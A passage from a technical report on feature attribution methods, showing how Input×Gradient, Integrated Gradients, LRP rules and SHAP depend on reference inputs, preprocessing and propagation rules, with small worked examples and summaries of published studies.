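# Objectiveness of feature attribution: how far Input×Gradient, LRP and occlusion depend on the choice of reference input

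## What an attribution is and which choices it leaves open

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring the model's inputs. For example, if a bank's model uses an applicant's income, age and debts to estimate the probability of default, an attribution gives each of those inputs a number for how much it contributed to that probability. The calculation is post-hoc, meaning that it runs after training and does not change the model. Hwang, Lee and colleagues note in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) that lenders, hospitals and public agencies use these scores to justify decisions to the people affected, and treat them as authoritative. But the scores also depend on settings that someone has to choose, because the model does not determine them.

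### Contributions and the reference input

The model is a function f that turns an input x = (x₁, …, x_d) with d features into a single number f(x). An attribution of f at x is a list of d numbers, one per feature, positive where the feature raised the output and negative where it lowered it.

If an applicant's debts added 0.2 to the predicted probability of default, that probability would have been 0.2 lower with some other amount of debt, and someone has to choose that amount. The reference input, written x′ and often called the baseline, supplies such a value for each feature to represent "feature absent". In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define every attribution relative to some x′. They argue that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. A model generally cannot run with an input missing,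 so it needs a substitute value. For images, they propose a black picture, where the prediction is neutral. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call the zero baseline "almost always wrong for image inputs", since a picture can contain black pixels.

Many methods satisfy completeness, which means that the contributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), the output at the input x minus the output at the reference input x′. This fixes the total but not how it is divided among the features.

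One way to set the features' shares is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. The calculation starts at the reference input, switches the features one at a time to their actual values, and records how much the output changes at each switch. A feature's Shapley value is the average change from switching it, taken over all possible orders. For d features, an exact calculation needs the output for all 2^d combinations of switched and unswitched features. Sarpong and Commey consider this generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so software often uses a sample of combinations instead.

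Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, moves all the features together. It follows the straight line from x′ to x, averages the derivative of the output with respect to each feature along the way, and multiplies that average by the distance the feature has travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the reference input to 1 at the input. The contributions sum to f(x) − f(x′) by the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, 20 to 300 points along the line are enough to approximate the integral.

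Integrated Gradients and the Shapley calculation can disagree even with the same reference input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Along the straight line from reference to input, x₁ is the smaller of the two, so Integrated Gradients credits it with the whole change of 1. In the Shapley calculation, the output stays at 0 after the first feature is switched, whichever goes first, and rises to 1 after the second, so averaging over both orders gives each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other seems somewhat subjective.

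Changing the reference input can also change how an attribution is divided between features. Sarpong and Commey take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). From the reference (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature 1/2. From the reference (1, 0), it gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, because only x₂ differs between the reference and the input. The model and the prediction are the same in both cases, and neither calculation contains an error.

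### Stability against what?

People who worry about results like these often say that attributions are unstable, but that word covers several complaints. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) surveyed the mathematical definitions in the literature in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* and found the same property called robustness in one paper, stability in another and fidelity in a third. There are at least three separate questions here.

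An attribution is most commonly called robust if it changes little when the input changes slightly. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes a common problem with attribution methods, which is that imperceptible changes to an image can alter the explanation without changing the prediction. It is hard to tell whether the method or the model is responsible, because a correct attribution should also change if the model reacts sharply to the small change. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to the usual tests in *Rethinking Robustness*. When they added uniform noise of at most 0.05 to an image, the network misclassified about half of the resulting images, and with noise of 0.06 it misclassified 85%, although the images were still close to the original. They therefore count two inputs as similar only if the model's score for the predicted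 class is also nearly the same.

An attribution can change when the model is retrained, because training involves chance and two runs on the same data yield different networks. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks, varying the starting weights, the order of the training data, dropout (the random switching-off of units during training), or all of these together. They then took pairs of networks with similar accuracy that predicted the same class for the same input, computed attributions with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and LRP, and counted how many of the highest-scoring features each pair shared. On tabular data, varying the starting weights generally produced the lowest overlap; on images, the overlap differed less between the sources of chance. Two networks that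 agree on a prediction may still compute it from different features, and then their attributions should differ, so low overlap is not by itself evidence against the attribution methods.

**Does the attribution change when only the explainer's settings change?** Here the model, input and prediction all stay the same, so the model cannot account for any difference. This question therefore bears most directly on the choice of reference input, and the rest of the report focuses on it.

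Hwang and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the effect of retraining a model from the effect of the explainer's settings. They studied SHAP, a family of methods that estimate Shapley values, in versions that fill in absent features from a "background" of data rows instead of from one reference input. They varied the random seed for training in one set of runs and the seed that picks the background rows in another. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on small datasets, while the explainer caused more on large ones. In tests of one neural network on held-out cases from a dataset of 45,000 credit records, the top feature differed between two runs with different random samples of 100 background rows in 42.9% of comparisons. Some of this disagreement is noise from SHAP's sampling of feature combinations, which the experiment could not fully separate from the effect of the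 rows.

More computation reduces that kind of noise, but not the gap between attributions that use a reference input of zero and attributions that use the training mean. The two references define different quantities, and each could be computed exactly.

### Objectiveness, and being stable but wrong

Objectiveness is the degree to which an attribution reflects the model rather than arbitrary choices made by the person explaining it. Papers that measure it use different formulas. In *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) used the term slightly differently, to mean that an attribution reflects the processing inside the network rather than looking reasonable to a human. They objected to tests that paste an irrelevant object into a picture and expect its pixels to score zero, because the network may have learned to use the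 object. They scored robustness separately, by how an attribution responds to masking part of the image.

That separation matters because an attribution can be stable and still wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-feature model, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2, and only that feature can account for the rise. But the function is flat above x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero and gives the feature no credit, regardless of the reference input.

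The SHAP experiments provide a less artificial case. One popular way to reduce the random variation is to compress the background data into a few cluster centres with the K-means algorithm. Hwang and colleagues found that reruns then agreed much better with one another. However, for a decision tree on the credit records, the top three features differed from those obtained with the full training data by more than the study's threshold in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for randomly drawn rows. The more stable attributions were therefore worse estimates of the attributions against the full data, but they were not simply wrong, because the cluster centres are a different background and so define a different target.

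### The choices an explainer has to make

Sarpong and Commey sort the settings of attribution methods into five choices.

| Choice | What it settles | Where it matters, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What it means for a feature to be absent | SHAP |
| Reference | What the input is compared with | Integrated Gradients |
| Path | The route from the reference input to the input | Integrated Gradients and its variants |
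| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs the model is run on | Occlusion |
| Conservation rule | What quantity passes back through the network, and how it is divided | LRP |

The choices overlap. Occlusion replaces a feature and records the change in output, so it needs a replacement value, which is a reference input. The value function can treat a feature such as income as absent in two ways. It can insert a reference income and leave the applicant's other features unchanged, even if that combination never occurs in real data, or it can average the model's output over the incomes that people with those other features actually have. The two procedures are guaranteed to agree only when the features are statistically independent. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output and divides the score among the units of each layer in turn, so its main choice is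 the rule for dividing the score. Input×Gradient multiplies each feature's value by the derivative of the output with respect to that feature, and has no visible setting.

Sarpong and Commey do not consider dependence on a reference input a defect, as long as the explainer states the reference and does not present the result as the only possible one.

Another choice, beyond the five, is which output to explain, and Sarpong and Commey include it in a checklist of things to report. Attribution methods need a single number to explain, as *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* (2022) notes, and a classifier produces several. It computes a raw score (a logit) for each class, then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. But if that amount varies with the input, the derivatives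 of the logits change, and attributions based on them can change too. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) uses this to alter the heat map for a picture of a soccer ball without altering the classifier's probabilities. Heat maps computed from the probabilities did not change.

The same freedom causes trouble even without tampering. LRP contributions sum to whichever output number one chooses to explain. In GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the raw logit of the target word is around −100, and *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) points out that LRP then explains an arbitrary offset. Its remedy is to subtract the average logit over the whole vocabulary first, or to explain the difference between two logits.

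The five also leave out what counts as a feature and on what scale it is measured. Standardising a column (subtracting its training mean and dividing by its spread) moves its zero to the training mean, so the same instruction to set all features to zero gives a different reference input. Hwang, Pliatsika and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, showed that routine steps such as grouping ages into a histogram can change which features SHAP ranks as important, and that someone could use this to hide discrimination.

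In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a model to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then kept the model fixed while replacing each age with the midpoint of an age band. Depending on the bands, between 45% and 94% of the people examined kept their predicted class while the SHAP score for age shifted by more than reruns alone would normally produce. The ranking of the features hardly changed. Patel also proved that, for the SHAP version in the experiment, coarsening the ages is exactly equivalent to explaining the original model at a coarsened input against a coarsened background. The shift is therefore not purely an artefact of the explainer, since both the age given to the model and the reference data changed.

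### A running example

A very small model is enough to show what the choice of reference input does to each method. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The model is a single ReLU unit, a common component of neural networks. It adds two features, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with zero. The output stays at zero until the features sum to more than 1, then rises one for one with either of them. The input to explain is (2, 1), which gives an output of 2.

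Suppose the first feature averages 2 in the training data and the second averages 0. The output is 1 at the training mean, (2, 0), and 0 at (0, 0). To satisfy completeness, the contributions must therefore sum to 1 if the reference input is the training mean, and to 2 if it is zero.

The formula treats the two features identically. The first has the larger value, 2, but that value is ordinary for it, while the second is one unit above its average, so it is not obvious which feature mattered more.

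## Input×Gradient and its hidden zero reference

Written as a formula, the Input×Gradient score of feature i is

Aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

One backward pass through a network yields all the derivatives, so the method takes very little compute. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) showed that multiplying the gradient by the input gives much better heat maps on images than the gradient alone.

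Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that some of the improvement may just come from the sharpness of the original picture, and they offer a better reason to multiply the gradient by the input. Suppose a model predicts someone's capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second. But if the person put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, $105,000 of the final $115,000 comes from the first. Input×Gradient gives these amounts, so it ranks the first investment higher. It compares each investment with having invested nothing, which is natural for money, but zero can be much harder to justify for other features.

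### A Taylor step towards zero

A first-order Taylor expansion estimates a function at one point from its value and derivatives at another. Starting from the input x, the estimate of the output at a reference input x′ is

f(x′) ≈ f(x) + Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x),

which rearranges to

f(x) − f(x′) ≈ Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x).

The left side is the total that completeness requires, and each term on the right is one feature's share of it. If x′ is zero, the shares are the Input×Gradient scores. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) derives Input×Gradient this way. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) state in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that Input×Gradient "implicitly uses a reference of all-zeros".

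The reference is easy to miss because the calculation never runs the model at zero. It takes the derivatives at the input and uses zero only as the point from which each feature's change is measured. *Opportunities and limitations of explaining quantum machine learning* (Gil-Fuster, Naujoks et al., 2024) lists a different method that takes the derivatives at the reference instead. The two methods can disagree completely. In the running example, f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), both derivatives are 1 at the input (2, 1), so Input×Gradient gives (2, 1). Both derivatives are 0 at the reference (0, 0), so the other method gives (0, 0).

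Input×Gradient is also a very crude version of Integrated Gradients. Cui and Fan (2026) note in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* that the Integrated Gradients formula reduces to xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ if the line starts at zero and the integral is approximated using only the gradient at the input. They complain that researchers have used gradient methods for years without saying what the results are relative to.

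### Where the approximation fails

For a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d + b, the derivatives are the same everywhere, so the approximation is exact. The contributions wᵢxᵢ add up to f(x) − f(0), which equals the output if b = 0. Ancona and colleagues showed that Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion give the same attributions on linear models if they all use zero as the reference.

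Neural networks are not linear. The best-known problem this causes for Input×Gradient is saturation, where the output no longer changes with the features that raised it. Input×Gradient then assigns those features zero attribution, as it did for the flat function described earlier.

Constant terms inside the network cause a different error. Shrikumar and colleagues (2017) consider a single unit, max(0, x − 10). Input×Gradient gives x a score of zero just below x = 10 and slightly more than 10 just above it, although the output barely changes. The running example has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the scores (2, 1) add up to 3 but the output is only 2 higher than at zero. Integrated Gradients from zero gives (4/3, 2/3), because the unit is active only on the last two thirds of the line. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) keeps the Input×Gradient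 scores and adds separate scores for the constants. In the example, the constant gets −1, which brings the total to 2, but this part of the explanation does not refer to any feature.

Input×Gradient can double-count interactions between features. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), each derivative is 1, so each feature scores 1 and the total is 2, although the output rises by only 1 from (0, 0). Each derivative is calculated with the other feature at its full value, so each score includes the whole joint effect.

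### When scaling the input scales the output

In some networks the approximation is exact despite the nonlinearities. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, consider functions for which multiplying every feature by a positive number α multiplies the output by αᵏ. The derivative at αx is then αᵏ⁻¹ times the derivative at x. Integrated Gradients from zero averages the derivatives over α from 0 to 1, and the average of αᵏ⁻¹ is 1/k, so

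IGᵢ = (1/k) · xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x).

The product x₁x₂ has k = 2, so Integrated Gradients gives each feature 1/2 where Input×Gradient gives 1. When k = 1, the two methods give the same attributions. A network built from ReLU units and the usual pooling operations has k = 1 if none of its layers adds a constant.

Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50) with and without constants. With constants, Input×Gradient differed from Integrated Gradients by 79% to 98% on average, depending on the network. Without constants, the difference was at most 1.2%, which they attributed to the numerical approximation of the integral. Removing the constants lowered top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five best guesses, by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points.

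This makes the approximation exact but keeps zero as the reference, because the equality holds only for Integrated Gradients from zero. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that features close to zero will generally get low scores, which can mislead. They consider zero a reasonable reference because a network without constants outputs zero there. But what zero means still depends on the preprocessing, as it does for standardised columns.

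### Moving the zero

In the running example, suppose an engineer subtracts the first feature's training mean of 2 and works with u₁ = x₁ − 2. To keep the predictions the same, the constant has to change from −1 to +1:

f = max(0, u₁ + x₂ + 1).

The input (2, 1) becomes (0, 1), and the output is still 2. Both derivatives are still 1, so Input×Gradient now gives (0, 1) instead of (2, 1). The first feature has gone from the most important to contributing nothing, although every prediction is the same.

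Input×Gradient scores change when a feature's zero point moves, but not when its unit is rescaled. Converting an income from euros to cents multiplies the value by 100 and divides the derivative by 100, so the score stays the same. Converting a temperature from Celsius to kelvin adds 273.15 to the value and leaves the derivative unchanged, so the score changes by 273.15 times the derivative. In general, adding a constant mᵢ to a feature and adjusting the model to compensate changes the score to (xᵢ + mᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is the score in the old coding with −mᵢ as the reference. Anyone who picks a zero point for the data therefore also picks a reference input for Input×Gradient, even if unintentionally.

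### The constant-shift test

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) based a test on this observation in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 (black background) to 1 (white stroke). They then built a second network for the same pictures with 1 subtracted from every pixel, giving values from −1 to 0. The second network needed no training because it kept the same weights, and only the constants of its first layer changed, from b to b − wᵀm, where w is a unit's weights and m the shift. The two networks therefore had identical outputs and derivatives for corresponding pictures, and both had an accuracy of 98.3%.

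Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should produce the same heat map for both networks, a requirement they call input invariance. Plain gradients, Guided Backprop and PatternNet passed. All three depend on the network and not directly on the pixel values. Methods that divide the output among the pixels did worse. The table includes a harder version of the test, in which the shift was a picture (a checkerboard or a hand-drawn cat) instead of the same number at every pixel.

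| Method | Reference | Uniform shift | Checkerboard or cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | Zero (implicit) | Fails | Fails |
| Integrated Gradients | Zero | Fails | Fails |
| Integrated Gradients | Black image | Passes | Fails |
| LRP (basic rule) | Zero | Fails | Fails |
| PatternAttribution | Estimated from the data | Passes | Passes |

Input×Gradient fails because it gives zero attribution to any pixel coded as zero. Those pixels are the black background in the first network and the brightest strokes, which are white, in the second.

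The "black image" was a uniform picture filled with the lowest pixel value in the data. A uniform shift changes that value by the same amount as every input pixel, so the difference between input and reference stays the same. After a checkerboard shift, the old black background becomes a checkerboard, but the reference is still uniform. If the experimenters had added the checkerboard to the reference too, Integrated Gradients would have passed. PatternAttribution passes because it calculates its reference from the covariance between a unit's inputs and its output, and adding a constant to the data does not change a covariance. Its attribution therefore depends on the dataset used to estimate the covariance.

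The cat came from a formula for producing any desired attribution. Pick an input x and a target list of scores s, and shift all the data by

m = s / (∂f/∂x) − x,

dividing feature by feature. The shifted input is x + m, and multiplying it by the gradient gives s. (Where the derivative is exactly zero, no shift can help, and the score stays at zero.) Kindermans and colleagues limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit remained visible. The cat still appeared in the heat maps of every method in the table except PatternAttribution.

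The formula also works on the running example, where shifting the data by (3, −4) gives the features scores of 5 and −3. The input becomes (5, −3) and the function becomes max(0, u₁ + u₂), so Input×Gradient returns (5, −3). These scores add up to the output, 2, so a completeness check would not catch the manipulation.

A method can pass the test and still be a poor explanation. Plain gradients pass because they do not compare the input with anything, which is also why they cannot show where the investor's $115,000 came from. They can also change when the model's predictions do not. Shrikumar and colleagues' 2016 paper deals with DNA sequences, in which each position has four features, one for each possible letter. The feature for the letter present is 1 and the rest are 0. Adding 5 to a unit's four weights at one position and subtracting 5 from its constant leaves its output unchanged for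 any real sequence, but raises all four of its derivatives there by 5. The paper recommends first subtracting the mean weight at each position, so that an input of zeros acts like an average letter.

### Is preprocessing part of the model?

A natural reply to the constant-shift test is that the two networks are different functions, since they take inputs from different ranges, so it is not surprising that a method gives different results for them. If we instead count the subtraction as the first step of the second model, both models take the original pixels from 0 to 1 and compute the same function, and Input×Gradient on those pixels gives the same heat map for both. Kindermans and colleagues concede something close to this when they say that normalising the data to undo the shift would fix many of the methods, but they object that this would not work for every possible transformation.

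The reply is right that the test does not show either heat map to be wrong. One measures contributions against a black picture and the other against a white one, and each follows correctly from its own zero. But the test does prove that the model's behaviour on the examples does not determine the scores.

Going back to the original data also helps only if zero means something in that data. Consider a model that uses a person's age, which the software calculates from the year of birth. For someone aged 40 in 2026, Input×Gradient on age gives 40 times the derivative for age. If the year of birth (1986) counts as the original input, the derivative changes sign and the score is −1986 times the derivative for age. The reference is a newborn for the first score and someone born in the year 0 for the second. Treating preprocessing as part of the model makes the two pipelines agree, but someone still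 has to decide which column counts as the original input.

### Words and the zero vector

That solution is not available for text, because a word is not a number and we cannot take a derivative with respect to it. A language model first looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word or word fragment, and Input×Gradient starts from those numbers. It produces a score for each number in the embedding, often hundreds per word, and someone then has to combine them into a single score.

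The usual way is to add them up with their signs:

A(word) = Σⱼ eⱼ · ∂f/∂eⱼ,

where eⱼ is the j-th number in the embedding. *Relation Extraction with Explanation* (2020) uses this sum to score whole sentences, each represented by one vector, and contrasts it with a sum of the absolute values of the derivatives. Another option is to add up the absolute values of the products. The choice can change the ranking. Suppose the products are 2 and −3 for one word, and 1 and 1 for another. The signed sums are −1 and 2, so the second word matters more, but the absolute values add up to 5 and 2, which puts the first word ahead.

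The signed sum is better justified. It is still a first-order Taylor estimate of how much the output would fall if the word's whole embedding went to zero. It also does not depend on the axes of the embedding space, which have no fixed meaning. Rotating all the embeddings and adjusting the next layer to compensate would leave the signed sums unchanged but would generally change the sums of absolute values.

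Both sums still depend on the reference. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest the zero embedding as a reference for text, but ordinarily no word has that embedding, so it is unclear in what sense it represents an absent word. Cui and Fan raise a similar problem for methods that multiply gradients by values at an inner layer of an image network. A layer full of zeros may not correspond to any picture, so they use the values that a chosen reference picture produces at that layer. The equivalent for text would be to replace zero with the embedding of an actual word or special symbol.

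The zero point of an embedding space is as arbitrary as that of a pixel. Many language models add a vector for each word's position to its embedding. If we added a constant vector to every word embedding and subtracted it from every position vector, the model would compute the same outputs, as long as it doesn't use the embeddings elsewhere. Each word's score would change by the product of that constant vector and the word's gradient, so the ranking could change too. People would notice a cat in the explanation of a handwritten digit, but Kindermans and colleagues doubt that anyone would notice the same manipulation in a language model.

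## LRP and the choice of propagation rule

LRP, which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, has no setting for a reference input. Instead, the user chooses the rule for dividing the output at each layer, and that rule determines what LRP compares each feature's value with.

### Sharing out the output

LRP first runs the network forwards and stores the activation (the output value) of every unit. It gives the output unit a relevance equal to the output itself, then passes relevance down one layer at a time. Suppose unit k computes the sum

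zₖ = Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ + bₖ

before applying its nonlinearity. Here aⱼ is the activation of unit j in the layer below, wⱼₖ is the weight of the connection and bₖ is a constant. Unit j contributes aⱼwⱼₖ to the sum, and under the basic rule, LRP-0, it receives the same fraction of unit k's relevance. Most units feed several units above them, so their relevance is a total:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) · Rₖ

The calculation repeats until it reaches the input layer, where the relevances are the feature scores.

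If the fractions at each unit add up to 1, every layer has the same total relevance and the feature scores add up to the output, f(x). *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) compares this conservation of relevance to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, since whatever flows into a unit flows out. Conservation resembles completeness, but under completeness the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). The two totals are equal only if the output at the reference input, f(x′), is zero.

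The scores also depend on how the rule treats constants. Samek and colleagues count the constant as another contributor, so it receives a share of the relevance. In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) write the same basic rule with only the inputs' contributions in the denominator. In the running example, max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) at the input (2, 1), the contributions are 2, 1 and −1, and the output is 2. If the constant receives a share, the features score (2, 1) and the constant scores −1. If only the features receive relevance, they split the output in the ratio 2 to 1 and score (4/3, 2/3).

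The basic rule also runs into trouble when a unit's contributions nearly cancel, because it then divides by a number close to zero. The epsilon rule adds a small number to the denominator, with the same sign as zₖ:

Rⱼ = Σₖ aⱼwⱼₖ / (zₖ + ε · sign(zₖ)) · Rₖ

This absorbs a little relevance at every unit, and proportionally more where zₖ is small.

### When LRP is the same as Input×Gradient

Ancona and colleagues proved that ε-LRP gives exactly the Input×Gradient scores if the network's only nonlinearities are ReLUs, the network does not multiply activations by one another, the bias terms are assigned their share of the relevance, and ε is small enough to ignore.

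The proof works down from the output and shows that every unit's relevance equals its activation times the derivative of the output with respect to that activation:

Rⱼ = aⱼ · ∂f/∂aⱼ

At the output, Rₖ = aₖ · ∂f/∂aₖ holds because the relevance is f and the derivative of f with respect to itself is 1. We assume it also holds for the layer containing unit k. If unit k is active, the ReLU leaves its sum unchanged, so aₖ = zₖ and Rₖ = zₖ · ∂f/∂aₖ. The rule divides by zₖ, which cancels, so unit j receives aⱼwⱼₖ · ∂f/∂aₖ from unit k. If unit k is inactive, its relevance and the derivative through it are both zero. By the chain rule, summing over all k gives aⱼ · ∂f/∂aⱼ, so the equation holds one layer further down. At the input layer, the relevance is therefore xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

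With another nonlinearity g, the same argument gives the ratio g(z)/z in place of the chain rule's slope g′(z). For tanh, this ratio is the average slope between 0 and z, which is still a sensible quantity. The sigmoid, however, equals 1/2 at z = 0, so the ratio grows without limit as z approaches zero. Ancona and colleagues found that epsilon-LRP failed to produce meaningful attributions for networks with sigmoid units because the scores were concentrated on a few features.

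In ReLU networks, the basic and epsilon rules therefore have the same hidden zero reference as Input×Gradient, so they also fail the constant-shift test. They also pick up the gradient's noise. When Samek and colleagues fed VGG-16 successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, the gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster from frame to frame than the score itself. Other LRP rules are designed to suppress this noise.

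### Favouring positive contributions

The gamma rule increases every positive weight by a factor of 1 + γ before calculating the shares:

Rⱼ = Σₖ aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) / Σⱼ′ aⱼ′(wⱼ′ₖ + γwⱼ′ₖ⁺) · Rₖ

Here w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. Samek and colleagues treat the constant as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1, so it appears in the denominator too. Setting γ = 0 gives the basic rule. As γ grows, the negative contributions matter less, and in the limit only the positive ones receive relevance.

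The alpha-beta rule divides relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (α · pⱼₖ/Pₖ − β · nⱼₖ/Nₖ) · Rₖ

Here pⱼₖ is the size of unit j's contribution to unit k if that contribution is positive, and zero otherwise; nⱼₖ is defined the same way for negative contributions. Pₖ and Nₖ are their sums over j. Conservation requires α − β = 1. Kohlbrenner and colleagues write the rule with a plus sign and require α + β = 1, so their β is negative. The usual settings are α = 1 with β = 0 and α = 2 with β = 1. The first ignores negative contributions and is also the limit of the gamma rule.

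Kohlbrenner and colleagues also describe a flat rule, which divides a unit's relevance equally among its inputs, whatever their values and weights.

The table applies these rules to the running example before and after the earlier shift of the first feature by 2. That shift turned the function into max(0, u₁ + x₂ + 1) and the input into (0, 1). Unless stated otherwise, every rule except the flat one assigns the constant its share of the relevance.

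| Rule | Original coding | First feature shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Basic, constant left out | (4/3, 2/3) | (0, 2) |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | (1.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | (4/3, 2/3) | (0, 1) |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | (8/3, 4/3) | (0, 2) |
| Flat | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

For the gamma rule, the contributions in the original coding are 4, 2 and −1, which add up to 5, so the features get 4/5 and 2/5 of the output. The shift also breaks conservation for α = 2, β = 1. After the shift, no contribution is negative, so the β term is zero. The second feature and the constant score 2 each, so the scores sum to 4 while the output is 2.

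Only the flat rule gives the same scores in both codings, but it does so by ignoring the weights the unit has learned. Kohlbrenner and colleagues count the matching scores as one of the rule's advantages, but they consider it unsuitable for fully connected layers, where every unit would spread its relevance over the whole layer below. In the first layers of an image network, each unit covers only a small patch, so the rule merely blurs the heat map.

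### A reference point for every unit

Deep Taylor decomposition, a theory from 2017, explains what these rules compare an input with. It applies the Taylor step from the previous section to one unit at a time instead of to the whole network. A unit's relevance depends on the layer below in a complicated way, so the theory replaces it with a simple model, Rₖ ≈ cₖaₖ, and treats cₖ as fixed. It then picks a reference point ã for the activations below, at which the unit's relevance is zero, and gives each input the share

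cₖwⱼₖ · (aⱼ − ãⱼ).

Different rules correspond to different reference points, as Samek and colleagues show for ReLU networks without bias terms. Under the basic rule, the reference point is zero. Under the gamma rule, each activation moves towards zero by a fraction of its size, and the reference point is where the unit's output reaches zero. The fraction is 1 + γ times as large for activations with positive weights.

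Take a unit max(0, a₁ − a₂) with activations (3, 1) and an output of 2.

| γ | Reference point | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (3, −1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.6) | (2.4, −0.4) |
| ∞ | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |

In the last row, the reference value for a₂ equals its actual value, so a₂ gets a score of zero even though it lowered the output. The gamma rule therefore reduces negative scores by moving the reference closer to the input wherever the weights are negative.

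Under the gamma rule, the reference points depend on the input and differ from unit to unit, so there is no single reference loan applicant to examine. An explainer who uses Integrated Gradients can at least ask whether the reference describes an applicant who could exist.

The same reasoning explains the rows of the earlier table in which the basic rule leaves out the constant. In the original coding, LRP's reference point is (2/3, 1/3), on the boundary where the two features add up to 1 and the output reaches zero. After the shift, it is (0, −1), which is (2, −1) in the original coding, another point on the same boundary. The reference point is where the line through the input and the coded zero meets this boundary, so it changes when the shift moves that zero.

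Shrikumar and colleagues introduced DeepLIFT in 2017. It is closely related to LRP but uses an explicit reference. As Ancona and colleagues describe it, the network runs once on the input and once on the reference, and the backward pass distributes the differences between the two runs. With the reference (0, 0), the running example gets scores of (4/3, 2/3), because the constant is the same in both runs and cancels. Shifting the reference with the data, to (−2, 0), leaves the scores unchanged. With a reference of zero, DeepLIFT gives the same scores as epsilon-LRP if the network has no constants and its nonlinearities are zero at zero.

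### Same function, different scores

Two networks that compute the same function have the same derivatives, so Input×Gradient gives them the same attributions. LRP rules that separate positive from negative contributions generally give them different attributions, because those contributions depend on the network's internal structure.

Suppose we add a third feature to the running example, x₃ = 1, which is never negative and which the model ignores. We then add two ReLU units that each copy x₃, and connect them to the final unit with weights of 100 and −100. Their contributions always cancel, so the function does not change. The basic rule assigns 100 and −100 to the two units, so x₃ receives zero. With α = 1 and β = 0, however, only the positive contributions count. These are 2, 1 and 100, so x₃ receives 100/103 of the output, or 1.94 out of 2.

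Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, made a similar change to VGG-19, a large image classifier. They arranged four images in a grid and gave each a classification head connected only to that image. They then inserted a layer with two extra units that collected activations from the disconnected images and cancelled each other out. The outputs stayed the same, but the positive-only rule now gave nearly all the relevance to images that could not have affected the score.

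Batch normalisation raises the same problem in ordinary networks. During prediction, a batch normalisation layer subtracts a fixed mean μ from each value, multiplies by a fixed factor s and adds a constant c. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a sum, and the next layer multiplies the sum by −1 and adds 5, for an output of 3. Applying the positive-only rule to each layer separately gives all the relevance to the constant, because the sum contributes −2. If the two layers are merged into one, the contributions are −3, 1 and 5, and the second input receives a relevance of 0.5.

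Canonization responds by rewriting the network in a standard form before LRP runs. A linear layer with weights w and constant b, followed by batch normalisation, becomes a single layer with

w_new = s · w and b_new = s · (b − μ) + c.

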